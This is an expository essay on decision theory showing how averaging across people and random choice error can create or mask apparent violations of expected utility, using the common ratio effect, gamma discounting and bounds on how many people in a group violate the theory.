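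The size of the gap depends on how much people differ. Ben and Dan differ widely, valuing an even chance of 100 at 25 and 71. Two people with exponents of 0.8 and 1.25 would value it at 42 and 57, and the test would then compare 24.7 with 25.3, a gap of 0.6 that an experiment could easily miss.

Other utility functions can reverse the gap. Suppose Ann's utility is linear, while Eve has a bill of 50 to pay and her utilities are 0.2 for 49, 0.25 for 50, 0.4 for 60, 0.5 for 70 and 1 for 100. Ann and Eve value a 50% chance of 100 at 50 and 70, an average of 60. They value a 50% chance of 60 at 30 and 49, an average of 39.5, but a 25% chance of 100 at 25 and 50, an average of 37.5. Independence fails again, this time with the safer gamble valued more highly.

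### Each person's own valuations still agree

Ben values a 50% chance of 100 at 25. He values a 50% chance of 25 at 6.25, the same as a 25% chance of 100. Dan values the first gamble at 70.71, and he values both a 50% chance of 70.71 and a 25% chance of 100 at 50. If each person is tested on their own amount, their average valuations of the two gambles also agree, at 28.13. The violation appeared only when both people faced a 50% chance of 47.86, an amount neither had named. It counts as a violation only if someone is supposed to hold the average valuation.

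An experimenter can avoid the problem by asking each person two matched questions: what sure amount is as good as a 50% chance of 100, and what prize, won with a 50% chance, is as good as a 25% chance of 100? Ben answers 25 both times and Dan answers 70.71 both times. The difference between each person's two answers is zero, so the average difference is also zero, however varied the group. Paired valuations work this way, although random error in the answers can complicate them.

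### When the median escapes

The median valuation avoids the problem if the same person is in the middle every time. Suppose Ann joins Ben and Dan. Her k of 1 lies between theirs, so her valuation of any chance of a single prize does too. The median for a 50% chance of 100 is her 50, and the medians for a 50% chance of 50 and a 25% chance of 100 are both 25. The three people's averages still fail the test, at 23.6 against 27.1.

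With an odd number of people who all have power utilities, the person with the middle k always supplies the median, so the median valuations are those of a real expected-utility maximiser. This is no longer guaranteed when different people supply the median for different gambles. Finn's utilities are 0.25 for 20, 0.5 for 60 and 1 for 100. If Finn replaces Ben, the median value of a 50% chance of 100 is Finn's 60, but the medians for a 50% chance of 60 and a 25% chance of 100 are Ann's 30 and 25. The medians break independence even though all three people are consistent.

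Tversky and Kahneman used medians, so the kind of averaging shown with Ben and Dan did not produce their weighting curve. *Four internal inconsistencies in Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) Cumulative Prospect Theory paper*, by Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, quotes the original report that fitting the median answers gave essentially the same parameters as taking the medians of the individual fits. For gains, the median weighting parameter was 0.61, where 1 means no distortion and lower values mean more. At least half of the individual fits therefore showed at least that much distortion.

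Medians can still contradict the theory they are meant to support. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's questions, participants named the prize x that would make an even chance of $20 or x as good as an even chance of $50 or $120. The median answer was $149. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would say $150, and the risk aversion in the theory's equations can only raise that figure. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that, if the median is taken at face value, at least half of the participants violated the theory on this question. The shortfall is only a dollar, so rounding could account for some of it.

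A set of medians also may not describe any one person. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, compare combining medians to building a typical American out of separate census statistics. Most residents are white, slightly more than half are women, and the average household has 2.63 members, but few people match the whole profile.

### The same arithmetic in discounting

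Economists found a parallel problem when they averaged people's attitudes to time. A person with a constant discount rate k values a payment after a delay t at e^(−kt) times its size. The factor pᵏ in a power-utility valuation equals e^(−kt) with t = ln(1/p), so a lower probability acts like a longer delay, and people with different attitudes to risk act like people with different discount rates. The proof about M(p) therefore applies to both risk and delay.

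Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give an example with a household of two. Each day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience. They choose between 10 units of utility today and 15 tomorrow by adding up their valuations. Today's reward has the higher total, 20 against 19.5. If both rewards are delayed by another day, the later one has the higher total, 13.35 against 13. The household seems biased towards the present, although Constantine would always take the earlier reward and Patience would always wait.

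Jackson and Yariv prove that adding up utilities produces this bias in any group whose members have different discount factors. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a reward after t days is 1/(1 + t), a standard form of hyperbolic discounting. Waiting one day halves the value, but waiting from day 9 to day 10 reduces it by only 9%. The household's behaviour also depends on whether it recalculates the average each day. If it keeps using the weights it calculated at the start, it can make a plan and stick to it.

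The economist Martin Weitzman made such averages influential in climate policy. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, asked 2,160 economists what rate governments should use to discount costs and benefits of climate projects. He found that even if every economist believes in a constant rate, the collective rate declines over time. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, explain that Weitzman averaged the economists' discount factors, not their rates. If two experts recommend 3% and 5%, the combined rate starts at 4% and falls to 3.6% for a payment 100 years away. If they recommend 1% and 7%, it also starts at 4% but falls to 1.7%. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) explains that people with high rates put almost no weight on the distant future, so people with low rates determine the average. Ben's opinion of long shots has almost no effect on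 the average for the same reason.

Majority voting would instead select the median rate, which stays constant. Freeman and Groom argue that the right way to combine the economists' answers depends on whether they are ethical views or forecasts. If the economists disagree about ethics, the full spread of opinion matters and there is a case for averaging their discount factors. If they are forecasting the same interest rate, much of the spread is error, which shrinks as more forecasts are combined. Under Weitzman's method, the 400-year rate is 32% of the short-term rate. Under the forecasting interpretation it is 72%, even if the survey contains only as much information as 12 independent experts. *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (Gollier, 2016) shows that no social preference within the standard discounted expected utility framework supports Weitzman's rule in general.

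Labour economists know the problem from unemployment data. If every worker has a constant chance of finding a job each week, but some have better chances than others, the group's rate of finding work still falls over time, because those with the best chances leave unemployment first. This led Birchby, Gigliotti and Sopher to ask, in *Consistency and Aggregation in Individual Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), whether the inverse S-shaped weighting curve might also be an artefact of aggregation.

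### Satisfying one theory and resembling another

Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, claim that a population whose members all satisfy one theory can collectively behave as if it satisfied a competing one. Ben and Dan are an example, since both maximise expected utility but their averages resemble prospect theory. Chen and colleagues add that a population can also collectively satisfy a version of its own theory with very different implications. The utility function that fits the averages in the first table is an example. It implies a liking for risk below 28 and a dislike of it above, while Ben dislikes risk at every amount and Dan likes it at every amount.

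Chen and colleagues say that larger samples and replications cannot detect or correct such artefacts, because the artefacts are properties of the population. A study of 1,000 people like Ben and 1,000 like Dan would still find averages of 22.90 and 28.13. The extra participants would only make the analyst more confident that the difference was real.

Differences in belief can also produce this curve. Ben and Dan agree about the probabilities but differ in their attitudes to risk. Jouini and Napp (2009), in *Cognitive biases and the representative agent*, studied expected-utility maximisers who share one utility function but disagree about the probabilities. The group divides its resources efficiently, and a single "representative agent" summarises its welfare. If utility is logarithmic, this agent's beliefs are a weighted average of the members' beliefs. Optimists put extra probability on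 very good outcomes and pessimists on very bad ones, so the average exaggerates the probability of both extremes. Jouini and Napp show that this distortion has the inverse S shape of prospect theory and can fit standard estimates of the weighting curve relatively well.

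## How random error in choices creates violations

Unlike Ben and Dan, real people often give different answers to the same question. This random error can produce a common ratio effect in a group's choice shares even if every member has the same expected-utility preferences. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers can therefore learn little from most existing evidence about whether people's underlying preferences produce the effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid replied in April 2026 that the evidence is still valid if researchers analyze it with the right test.

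### An error added to each gamble

In the additive noise model, a person has a fixed utility function but adds a random error to each gamble's expected utility before comparing the two. The errors average zero, and their size has nothing to do with the gamble's probabilities. For the common ratio pair, let

d = EU(A) − EU(B) = u(x) − p·u(y).

The person chooses A if d is larger than B's error minus A's error. The probability of this is F(d), which rises with d. F(d) equals one half when d is zero, because the choice then depends only on error.

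Cutting the winning probabilities by the factor r shrinks the difference in expected utility to rd, but the errors stay as large as before. So

share choosing A = F(d), and share choosing C = F(rd).

Suppose the errors are logistic, so F(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected utilities in place of scores. Let p be 0.5 and r be 0.1, and give everyone in the group a utility of 10 for the smaller prize and 14 for the larger one. A then has an expected utility of 10 and B of 7, so d is 3 and 95% choose A. C has an expected utility of 1 and D of 0.7, so the difference is only 0.3. People often choose D by mistake when the difference is this small, and only 57% choose C. The group fails the weak test by 38 percentage points, although its members have identical tastes that obey expected utility.

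The direction of the violation depends on the prizes. If the larger prize has a utility of 26, everyone prefers B, and the shares become 5% for A and 43% for C, which is the reverse of the common ratio effect. Experimenters will therefore tend to find the common ratio effect if they pick prizes for which most people take the sure thing, and the reverse effect if they pick prizes for which most people gamble.

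The argument relies on people making more mistakes when two options are close in value. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues trace this pattern through more than a century of work in psychology and neuroscience, beginning with experiments on telling similar stimuli apart.

In the same example, random error does not create a violation of the strong test. Multiplying d by r does not change its sign, so F(d) and F(rd) are on the same side of one half. In the first group the shares were 95% and 57%, and no value of r, however small, could have brought the second below 50%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that this holds well beyond the additive model. Errors may be larger for some pairs of gambles than for others, and the errors on two gambles may be correlated. The test requires only a single utility function for which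 the group chooses one gamble over another at least half the time exactly when the first gamble's expected utility is at least as high as the second's.

### When people also differ

A group whose members have different utility functions may not meet that condition. The following example is an original calculation in which the errors are still logistic, p is 0.5 and r is 0.1. The cautious people from the previous example make up 60% of the group. The other 40% are bold, with a utility of 10 for the smaller prize and 40 for the larger.

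| | Share of group | d | Choose A | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 3 | 95% | 57% |
| Bold | 40% | −10 | 0% | 27% |
| Whole group | 100% | | 57% | 45% |

The majority chooses A over B and D over C. This is a common ratio effect by the strong test, even though everyone in the group has expected-utility preferences and makes errors of the same size.

When the differences in expected utility are large relative to the errors, almost everyone chooses what they prefer. The share then comes close to a count of heads, and 60% of the heads are cautious. With C and D the differences are small. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, where each unit of difference moves a person's probability of choosing C by about a quarter of a unit. Averaged over the group, this gives

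share choosing C ≈ ½ + r × (average d)/4.

The average d is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10, or −2.2, so the formula gives 44.5%, close to the exact 45.2%. The bold minority's preference is more than three times as strong as the cautious majority's, and this now pulls the share below half. Cutting the probabilities has changed the group's choice from roughly a vote to roughly a comparison of average utilities.

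The change is gradual as r falls. The share choosing C is already 49% when r is 0.5, and it is 44% when r is 0.25. When r is as low as 0.01, the share is back up to 49% because nearly every choice is a toss-up, but it is still below 50%, contrary to the majority's preference.

Averaging utilities across people requires a common unit. Here that unit is a fixed multiple of each person's own error, so the average gives extra weight to people who make fewer mistakes. Suppose the bold people's tastes stay the same but their errors become ten times as large. This has the same effect on their choices as dividing their utilities by ten. The group then chooses A 68% of the time and C 53% of the time, and the reversal disappears.

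The example drops the assumption that everyone shares one utility function. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that they need something like it when they write that data from different people are useful only to the extent that the population has some preferences in common. Differences between people don't create violations on their own, since a varied group without errors keeps exactly the same shares. Errors alone don't create violations of the strong test either, but errors and differences together can.

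Even then, the disagreement has to be lopsided. If people's values of d are spread symmetrically around a central value, that value determines which side of one half both shares fall on, whatever r is. A reversal requires a majority that mildly prefers one option and a minority that strongly prefers the other. For example, a group that is 60% mildly bold (d = −3) and 40% strongly cautious (d = 10) would choose A 43% of the time and C 55% of the time, which is a reverse effect by the strong test.

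McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) give a starker case, with a different pattern of errors, in their online appendix. Two thirds of a population prefer A and C, and one third prefer B and D. If the first group always picks A but chooses between C and D at random, while the second group never makes a mistake, A's share is two thirds and C's is one third. The appendix also gives a limit on the effect of such errors. If error affects the choice between C and D at least as much as the choice between A and B, C's share can never be less than half of A's. People who prefer A still choose C at least half the time, and people who prefer B choose C at least as often as A, because they make mistakes at least as often when choosing between C and D.

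### Asking what the gambles are worth

To get around the problem, McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to value gambles instead of choosing between them. Their online experiment gave 900 participants matched pairs of questions like those Ben and Dan answered. Half of the questions fixed the larger prize at $30 and asked participants to name the smaller one, first as a sure amount and then as a prize won with probability r. Someone with a common ratio preference names a higher amount the second time, because the smaller prize no longer has the appeal of certainty. The other half fixed the smaller prize and asked for the larger one.

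If each answer is the person's true valuation plus an error that averages zero, the errors cancel in a large sample, so the average difference for a group of expected-utility maximisers is still zero.

Each participant answered questions for five values of p, between 0.1 and 0.9, and one value of r, which was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Across participants, this gave 15 comparisons for each kind of question. In the $30 questions, the average difference was in the direction of the common ratio effect in three comparisons and in the reverse direction in 12, according to the tables in McGranaghan and colleagues' appendix. It ranged from −$2.05 to +$1.00. Prospect theory, fitted to the same participants' valuations of B, predicted differences between $3.15 and $8.63 in the direction of the common ratio effect.

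The researchers also counted how many people gave a higher answer in one question than in the other. Of the 30 comparisons, the common ratio effect was significantly more common in five and the reverse effect in 11. McGranaghan and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. But the comparison closest to Kahneman and Tversky's original gambles, with p at 0.8 and r at 0.2, showed the effect in both kinds of question. In the $30 version, 140 people's answers fitted the common ratio effect and 104 people's fitted the reverse, compared with 174 and 79 in the other version.

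### Errors in the valuations

Valuation tests are free of bias from random error only if the error affects the stated amount directly. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that in the additive noise model McGranaghan and colleagues used to criticise choice experiments, the error affects utility instead. When utility is curved, an error that averages zero in utility doesn't average zero in dollars.

For example, suppose Ben's utility is the square root of the dollar amount, so a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 5 for him. He is equally likely to judge it 1 too high or 1 too low. When he names a sure amount that is just as good, its utility is therefore 4 or 6, which is $16 or $36. His average answer is $26, while his true valuation is $25. Next he names the prize that would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 12.5% chance of $100. The 12.5% chance has an expected utility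 of 1.25, which the same error of 1 turns into 0.25 or 2.25. Because he has only a 25% chance of winning the prize, its utility must be four times as large, 1 or 9. He answers $1 or $81, which averages $41, although the true answer is still $25.

The smaller probability magnifies the error fourfold, and because Ben's utility function is curved, the larger error raises the average. Ben therefore appears to have a strong common ratio preference when he has none. For someone like Dan, whose utility curves the other way, the bias is towards the reverse effect.

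Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove a stronger result for a person whose utility is the amount raised to a power between 0 and 1, and whose errors can differ freely in size between the two questions. If p is above one half, then for any pair of positive average valuations, some combination of curvature and error sizes produces it. For an 80% chance of $30, someone with a square-root utility function could average anything between $19.20 and $38.40 on either question. A researcher therefore cannot tell whether the person obeys expected utility by checking whether the two averages are equal.

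The theorem proves that the test can mislead, but it doesn't explain the 2024 results. McGranaghan and colleagues had already noted that the bias favours a common ratio effect if people are cautious and their errors are the same size in both questions, but the study's averages mostly went the other way. To attribute this to the bias, a critic would have to argue that the participants' utility functions curved like Dan's, or that their utility errors were much larger when they compared a gamble with a sure amount.

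The sign test, which counts how often each answer is higher, avoids the problem with Ben's averages. He answers $16 or $36 to one question and $1 or $81 to the other, and if his errors are independent, the second answer is higher in two of the four combinations. The test can still go wrong when the errors are related. Suppose a group's true valuation is $25, and a third of its members answer $25 to the first question and $24 to the second, a third answer $26 and $25, and a third answer $24 and $26. The answers to both questions are spread evenly around $25, but two thirds of the group give a higher answer to the first. Matching each error in one question with a particular error in the other seems contrived, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that independence is also a strong assumption when the same person answers both questions.

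The table compares the four tests. A test is fair if a group with expected-utility preferences can fail it only because of sampling error. The example of the cautious and bold people shows why the strong test fails in the last row.

| | Weak test | Strong test | Average valuations | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random expected utility | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Additive noise, one utility function | Biased | Fair | Biased if utility is curved | Fair if errors are independent |
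| Additive noise, different utility functions | Biased | Biased | Biased if utility is curved | Fair if errors are independent |

The sign test handles differences between people because it compares each person's two answers before counting across people. If independent additive errors were the right model of a varied population, the 2024 sign tests would be better evidence than any pair of choice shares. Those tests give little support to a general common ratio effect. But people may have other difficulties with valuation questions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that research on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, typically finds that valuations are biased compared with choices.

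### Which noise model counts as expected utility

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object to calling the additive noise model a version of expected utility. The model adds a separate error to each gamble, and no rule connects the error on a gamble with the error on a mixture that contains it. As a result, the ranking that a person acts on violates independence with probability one. In their view, a researcher who adopts this model has assumed that people violate expected utility before running the test.

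They prefer random expected utility, which adds the error to the utility of the prize, so a chance p of winning x is worth p·(u(x) + error). Multiplying both gambles' chances of winning by a fraction r then shrinks the error and the difference in expected utility by the same factor, so the choice shares don't change. By this standard, the large majority of earlier experiments count against expected utility.

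The additive model also makes odd predictions. In one of Echenique and Tserenjigmid's examples, a person compares $10 for sure with a 90% chance of $30, and the difference in expected utility is so large that error never overturns it and the person always takes the gamble. When all the probabilities are divided by four, the same person chooses the safer option 21% of the time. Additive errors can even lead people to choose a strictly worse gamble, which never happens under random expected utility. If Ben's errors are logistic, he will choose a 49% chance of $100 over a 50% chance of $100 in nearly 48% of cases, because their expected utilities differ by only 0.1.

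Other ways of adding error don't fully solve the problem. Suppose the probability of choosing gamble A over gamble B is A's expected utility divided by the sum of both gambles' expected utilities. If these are 10 for A and 7 for B, A's share is 59%. Dividing both by ten leaves the share unchanged, so this model passes the common ratio test. But if we replace each gamble with a 10% chance of that gamble and a 90% chance of the smaller prize, which has a utility of 10, the expected utilities become 10 and 9.7 and A's share drops to 51%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that every model in which the probability of choosing a gamble rises with its expected utility, and depends only on the two gambles' expected utilities, violates linearity somewhere.

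McGranaghan and colleagues instead count someone as an expected-utility maximiser if that person's valuations would agree without noise, whatever errors the person then makes. On this view, an error, such as misreading a price tag, is a failure to act on a preference, so it need not satisfy the axioms.

The disagreement is therefore partly about a word, but the two models also make different predictions. Random expected utility implies that people waver no more between C and D than between A and B. Additive noise implies that they waver more between C and D, and that the common ratio effect becomes stronger or weaker as the sure amount changes. McGranaghan and colleagues tested the prediction about the sure amount by giving the same 900 people ordinary pairs of choices. They used a 90% chance of $30 as the gamble, set r at 0.2, and offered different groups $10, $14, $18 or $22 for sure. The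 share choosing A exceeded the share choosing C by 2.5, 6.0, 10.0 and 27.7 percentage points. Additive noise predicts this rise. The positive differences at the three lower amounts are harder to explain, because the groups' average valuations of the gamble were above $20, so noise alone should have tilted the results towards the reverse effect. However, none of those three differences was large enough to rule out chance.

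Their regressions are also consistent with both explanations. In the questions that varied the larger prize, people were more likely to show the common ratio effect when the prizes made the safer gamble more attractive, as the noise account requires. When the researchers corrected for errors in the valuations, this relationship shrank from about 0.8 percentage points per dollar to 0.2 and became statistically indistinguishable from zero. The relationship between a person's own valuation gap and their choices grew from about 2 points per dollar to nearly 8. People whose valuations showed a common ratio preference tended to show the effect in their choices.

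### Tests that reject too little or too much

Blavatskyy and colleagues collected 143 earlier designs, which the two sides interpret in opposite ways. Echenique and Tserenjigmid report that, on average, 67% of participants chose A and 48% chose C. A's share was higher than C's in 79% of the designs.

McGranaghan and colleagues asked which pairs of choice shares a population with expected-utility preferences could produce if each person chose their preferred gamble at least half the time. Nearly all pairs are possible. For example, if 70% choose A, the share choosing C can be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The results of most of the 143 designs fall within these limits, so they don't refute expected utility combined with noise of an unspecified kind.

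Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test this lenient could hardly refute anything. They simulated choosers who follow prospect theory, with A as a sure 12, B as a 50% chance of 30 and r at 0.2. In each simulated study the choosers answered each question 100 times, with random errors. The lenient criterion rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 studies, while the strong test rejected it in 9,727.

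Under the strong test, 41% of the 143 designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse effect. When designs are weighted by their number of participants, about half fail the test in one direction or the other. These figures ignore sampling error in the observed shares, so a design with shares of 51% and 49% counts as a violation. If the criterion allows for sampling error, so that results just short of one half can also qualify, 51% of designs show the common ratio effect and 6% show the reverse.

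But the simulation measures only how often the test detects real violations of expected utility, not how often it rejects expected utility for people who satisfy it. In a large enough sample of the cautious and bold people described earlier, the strong test would reject expected utility every time. The test gets its power by assuming that everyone in the group has the same preference, which the two shares cannot confirm.

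### Where experimenters look

In the 2024 choice data, the strong test detects the common ratio effect in only 10% of experiments and the reverse in another 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the low rate mainly to the choice of gambles. Earlier experimenters usually picked a sure amount between 75% and 100% of B's average winnings to make the decision close. McGranaghan and colleagues deliberately used a much wider range. If the sure amount is far too low or too high, even someone with a strong common ratio preference will choose the same way in both pairs.

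Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated one person who follows prospect theory without error, using every combination of whole-number prizes from 1 to 10 and probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Only 383 of the 3,645 combinations (10.5%) produced the common ratio effect, which is similar to the rate in the 2024 data. In all 383, the sure amount was between 80% and 120% of the gamble's average winnings.

But the simulation can't account for the other 10%. The simulated chooser never shows the reverse effect, while the real participants showed it as often as the standard one. A wider range of gambles explains why the effect is rarer in the new data, but not why both directions are equally common.

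Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that the test requires the traditional choice of gambles. An experimenter can find A-then-D choices only if people prefer A, so the prizes have to make A attractive to most of the group. But under the same conditions, additive noise lowers C's share below A's, so the gambles needed to detect a real effect can also produce an artificial one.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, examined how narrow the earlier search had been. Of the 143 designs, 48 used Kahneman and Tversky's exact probabilities, with p at 0.8 and r at 0.25. In those designs A's share exceeded C's by an average of 30.5 points, compared with 19 points in the others. They also ran a new experiment in which 2,102 people valued gambles at 20 combinations of p and r. This time they did find a common ratio preference in the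 average valuations, which grew stronger as r fell and disappeared at the two highest values of r.

### How large a gap error can produce

The size of the gap at Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities helps to narrow the dispute. Under additive noise, a person's probability of choosing the safer gamble falls by F(d) − F(d/4) between the two pairs. With logistic errors, this fall is largest when d is about 2.8, where the person chooses A 94% of the time and C 67% of the time, a gap of 27.5 points. With normally distributed errors, the largest gap is 29 points. These limits, which are original calculations, hold for any mixture of expected-utility maximisers, including groups that fail the strong test, because a group's average gap cannot exceed the largest gap that any member could show.

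The gap averages 30.5 points across the 48 designs. Logistic or normal errors alone could come close to that only if practically every participant were at the one distance from indifference that produces the most distortion. In a real group, some people are nearly indifferent and others prefer B, which reduces or reverses the gap. These errors can therefore explain part of the average gap but hardly all of it.

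Kahneman and Tversky's own result is harder to explain by random error. According to Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 80% of their participants chose A and 35% chose C, a gap of 45 points. In a group with a single utility function, C's share could not have fallen below 50%. In a mixed group with additive errors of any distribution, it could not have fallen below 40%, because C's share must be at least half of A's. The observed 35% is only five points below that second limit, which could be chance in a small sample, but the errors would also have to take an extreme form, barely affecting the choice between A and B while making the choice between C and D a coin toss for everyone who preferred A.

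Another method uses response times to avoid assuming any particular distribution of errors. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose between 18 pairs of gambles, repeating each pair 11 times and recording the time each choice took. People tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. The researchers compared how often a student had chosen each gamble within one second, two seconds, and so on. If one gamble was chosen at least as often as the other within every time limit, and more often within some, then every model in a very broad class that fits the student's data must give that gamble the higher utility. The class includes models with additive noise and random expected utility models.

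The condition was met in almost 90% of cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree with McGranaghan and colleagues that earlier data could not separate preference from noise, but in their own data they found students who preferred A to B and D to C by this standard. No assumption about errors within the class can reconcile those preferences with expected utility. Where the condition fails, the method is inconclusive, so the number of violations it finds is a minimum.

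## How opposite violations cancel in the pooled shares

Pooled choice shares can hide violations of expected utility as well as create them. If some people violate it by choosing A and D while others violate it by choosing B and C, the two groups shift the shares in opposite directions. When the groups are the same size, the shares look exactly as they would if everyone maximised expected utility. Methods that follow each person, like Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' use of response times, can detect violations one chooser at a time, which choice shares cannot do.

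### The net difference

Anyone who answers both common ratio questions gives one of four pairs of answers. Let AC stand for the fraction of the group that chooses A and C, and let AD, BC and BD stand for the other three fractions. AD is then the fraction with the common ratio effect, and BC the fraction with the reverse effect. Everyone who chooses A belongs to AC or AD, and everyone who chooses C belongs to AC or BC, so

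share choosing A = AC + AD, and share choosing C = AC + BC.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes AC:

share choosing A − share choosing C = AD − BC.

The weak test uses only the left-hand side of the equation, so it measures how many more people show the common ratio effect than the reverse effect. People with consistent answers don't affect the result. The equation is only a count of answers, so it holds regardless of people's tastes or how many mistakes they make, provided the same people answer both questions.

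Suppose 40% of a group choose A and D, 40% choose B and C, 10% are consistently cautious (A and C), and 10% are consistently bold (B and D). Then 50% choose A and 50% choose C, so the group passes the weak test exactly, although 80% of its members have violated expected utility. An analyst who assumed the theory was true would conclude that half the group is cautious and half is bold, when only 10% are consistently cautious and 10% consistently bold. As with averaged valuations, a larger sample would not correct this.

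### How many violators the shares allow

The two shares do put limits on the number of violators. Call them a for A and c for C. Adding the first two equations gives a + c = 2·AC + AD + BC, so

fraction of violators = a + c − 2·AC.

AC cannot be negative, so the fraction is at most a + c. The same reasoning applied to the shares choosing B and D shows that it is at most 2 − a − c. It is also at least the difference between a and c, because AD + BC can never be smaller than the gap between AD and BC. Putting these together,

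|a − c| ≤ fraction of violators ≤ the smaller of a + c and 2 − a − c.

Each limit can be reached for any pair of shares. If both shares are 50%, the fraction of violators can be anything from 0 to 100%. If both are 90%, it cannot exceed 20%, because every violator chose either B or D, and only 10% of the group chose each.

A group that fails the weak test can still be demonstrably more consistent than one that passes. If everyone chooses A and 90% choose C, both limits equal 10%, so exactly one person in ten has violated the theory. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, make this point with shopping data and warn that a statistical test loses this information if it only measures how far the shares are from a rational pattern.

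Regenwetter and colleagues applied this reasoning to the choices that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, starting with the other of Allais's two examples. In the first question, participants chose between 2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second question replaced a 66% chance of 2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options. Under independence, this should not change anyone's choice, but 82% took the safer option in the first question and 83% took the riskier one in the second.

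Between 65% and 99% of people could have violated expected utility. The figure would be 65% if as many people as possible answered consistently. It would be 99% if all of the 82% who took the sure amount in the first question chose the riskier gamble in the second, and all of the 17% who chose the safer option in the second question had taken the riskier one in the first.

The table gives the limits for this pair and for three common ratio pairs. One is the choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Another offered a sure one-week tour or a 50% chance of a three-week tour, then reduced these chances to 10% and 5%. The last began with a 90% chance of 3,000 or a 45% chance of 6,000 and reduced these chances to 0.2% and 0.1%. The limits for all violators come from Regenwetter and colleagues, and the split by direction is an original calculation from the same shares.

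| | Safer option, first question | Safer option, second question | Safer then riskier | Riskier then safer | All violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais pair | 82% | 17% | 65–82% | 0–17% | 65–99% |
| $3,000 or $4,000 | 80% | 35% | 45–65% | 0–20% | 45–85% |
| Holidays | 78% | 33% | 45–67% | 0–22% | 45–89% |
| 3,000 or 6,000 | 86% | 27% | 59–73% | 0–14% | 59–87% |

Taken at face value, these results prove that a large part of the population violated expected utility, without anyone having to look at any individual's pair of answers. But the proof depends on treating the sample shares as exact population figures, as Regenwetter and colleagues do. Each sample had fewer than a hundred people, so every limit could be off by several percentage points.

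The formula also requires the same population to answer both questions. For the two mismatched panels described earlier, it would imply that at least 30% of raters were violators when none were.

Finally, the limits apply to people's answers, not their preferences. At least 45% of people gave inconsistent answers about the $3,000 and $4,000 gambles, but if choices contain random error, some of them may have expected-utility preferences and have made a mistake.

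The evidence is much weaker when the gap is small. In a single study with the average shares from Blavatskyy and colleagues' designs, 67% for A and 48% for C, the fraction of violators could be anywhere from 19% to 85%.

The shares also don't show whether the same people produce the different effects. Regenwetter and colleagues examined twelve of the effects in the 1979 paper, several of which don't involve independence. At most 77% of the population could show all twelve, and possibly nobody does. If the four pairs in the table describe one population, at least 65% of people must violate independence on at least one pair, and people must violate it on more than two pairs on average. But possibly no one violates it on all four.

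### A population with no rational members

Caliari and Petri take the idea to its extreme by asking when the pooled choices of an entirely rational population could also have come from one in which nobody is rational. They study choice from menus, with no probabilities involved. A rational person has a fixed ranking and always picks the highest-ranked option available. Someone who picks steak from a menu, then switches to chicken when the restaurant removes a third dish, is not rational in this sense.

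Their main example has three dishes, chicken, steak and frogs' legs. All the diners rank frogs' legs last. Half prefer chicken to steak, and the other half prefer steak to chicken. Nobody orders frogs' legs when another dish is available, so chicken and steak each get half the orders whether or not frogs' legs are on the menu.

The restaurant's records would be the same if these diners were replaced by two other groups of equal size. People in the first group order chicken when the choice is between chicken and steak, but steak when frogs' legs are also available. People in the second group do the opposite. Every diner in these groups is inconsistent, but half still order chicken from each menu and half order steak.

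The example depends on an exact balance. Suppose 51% of the original diners rank chicken first and 49% rank steak first, so 51% order chicken from each menu. An inconsistent diner who orders chicken from the longer menu must order steak from the shorter one. In any group with these shares, only 49% order steak from the shorter menu, so at least 2% must order chicken both times, and those people are rational.

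That means at least 2% of the population is consistent, but the other 98% could all be inconsistent. The common ratio formula gives the same maximum when a and c are both 51%, since 2 − 1.02 = 0.98. Whenever the two shares match, the maximum fraction of violators is twice the minority share.

### When rational tastes are varied enough

The theorem covers any number of options. Suppose there are K menus with at least two options each. For each ranking of the options, we add up the shares of people who chose the highest-ranked option in each menu, leaving out the menu that contains only the two lowest-ranked options. A population with no rational members can produce the data if and only if this sum is at most K − 2 for every ranking.

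The "only if" half follows from counting. Someone who follows a ranking on all K − 1 remaining menus is rational, whichever option they take from the menu set aside. An irrational person can therefore agree with the ranking on at most K − 2 of those menus. If everyone is irrational, the average number of agreements is also at most K − 2. The "if" half of Caliari and Petri's proof is harder, and constructs an irrational population whenever the sums stay within the limit.

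With three dishes there are four menus, so the limit is 2. For the ranking that puts chicken first and frogs' legs last, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 when tastes are evenly divided, and 0.51 + 0.51 + 1 = 2.02 when they are unevenly divided. The second sum exceeds the limit by 0.02, so 2% of people must be rational.

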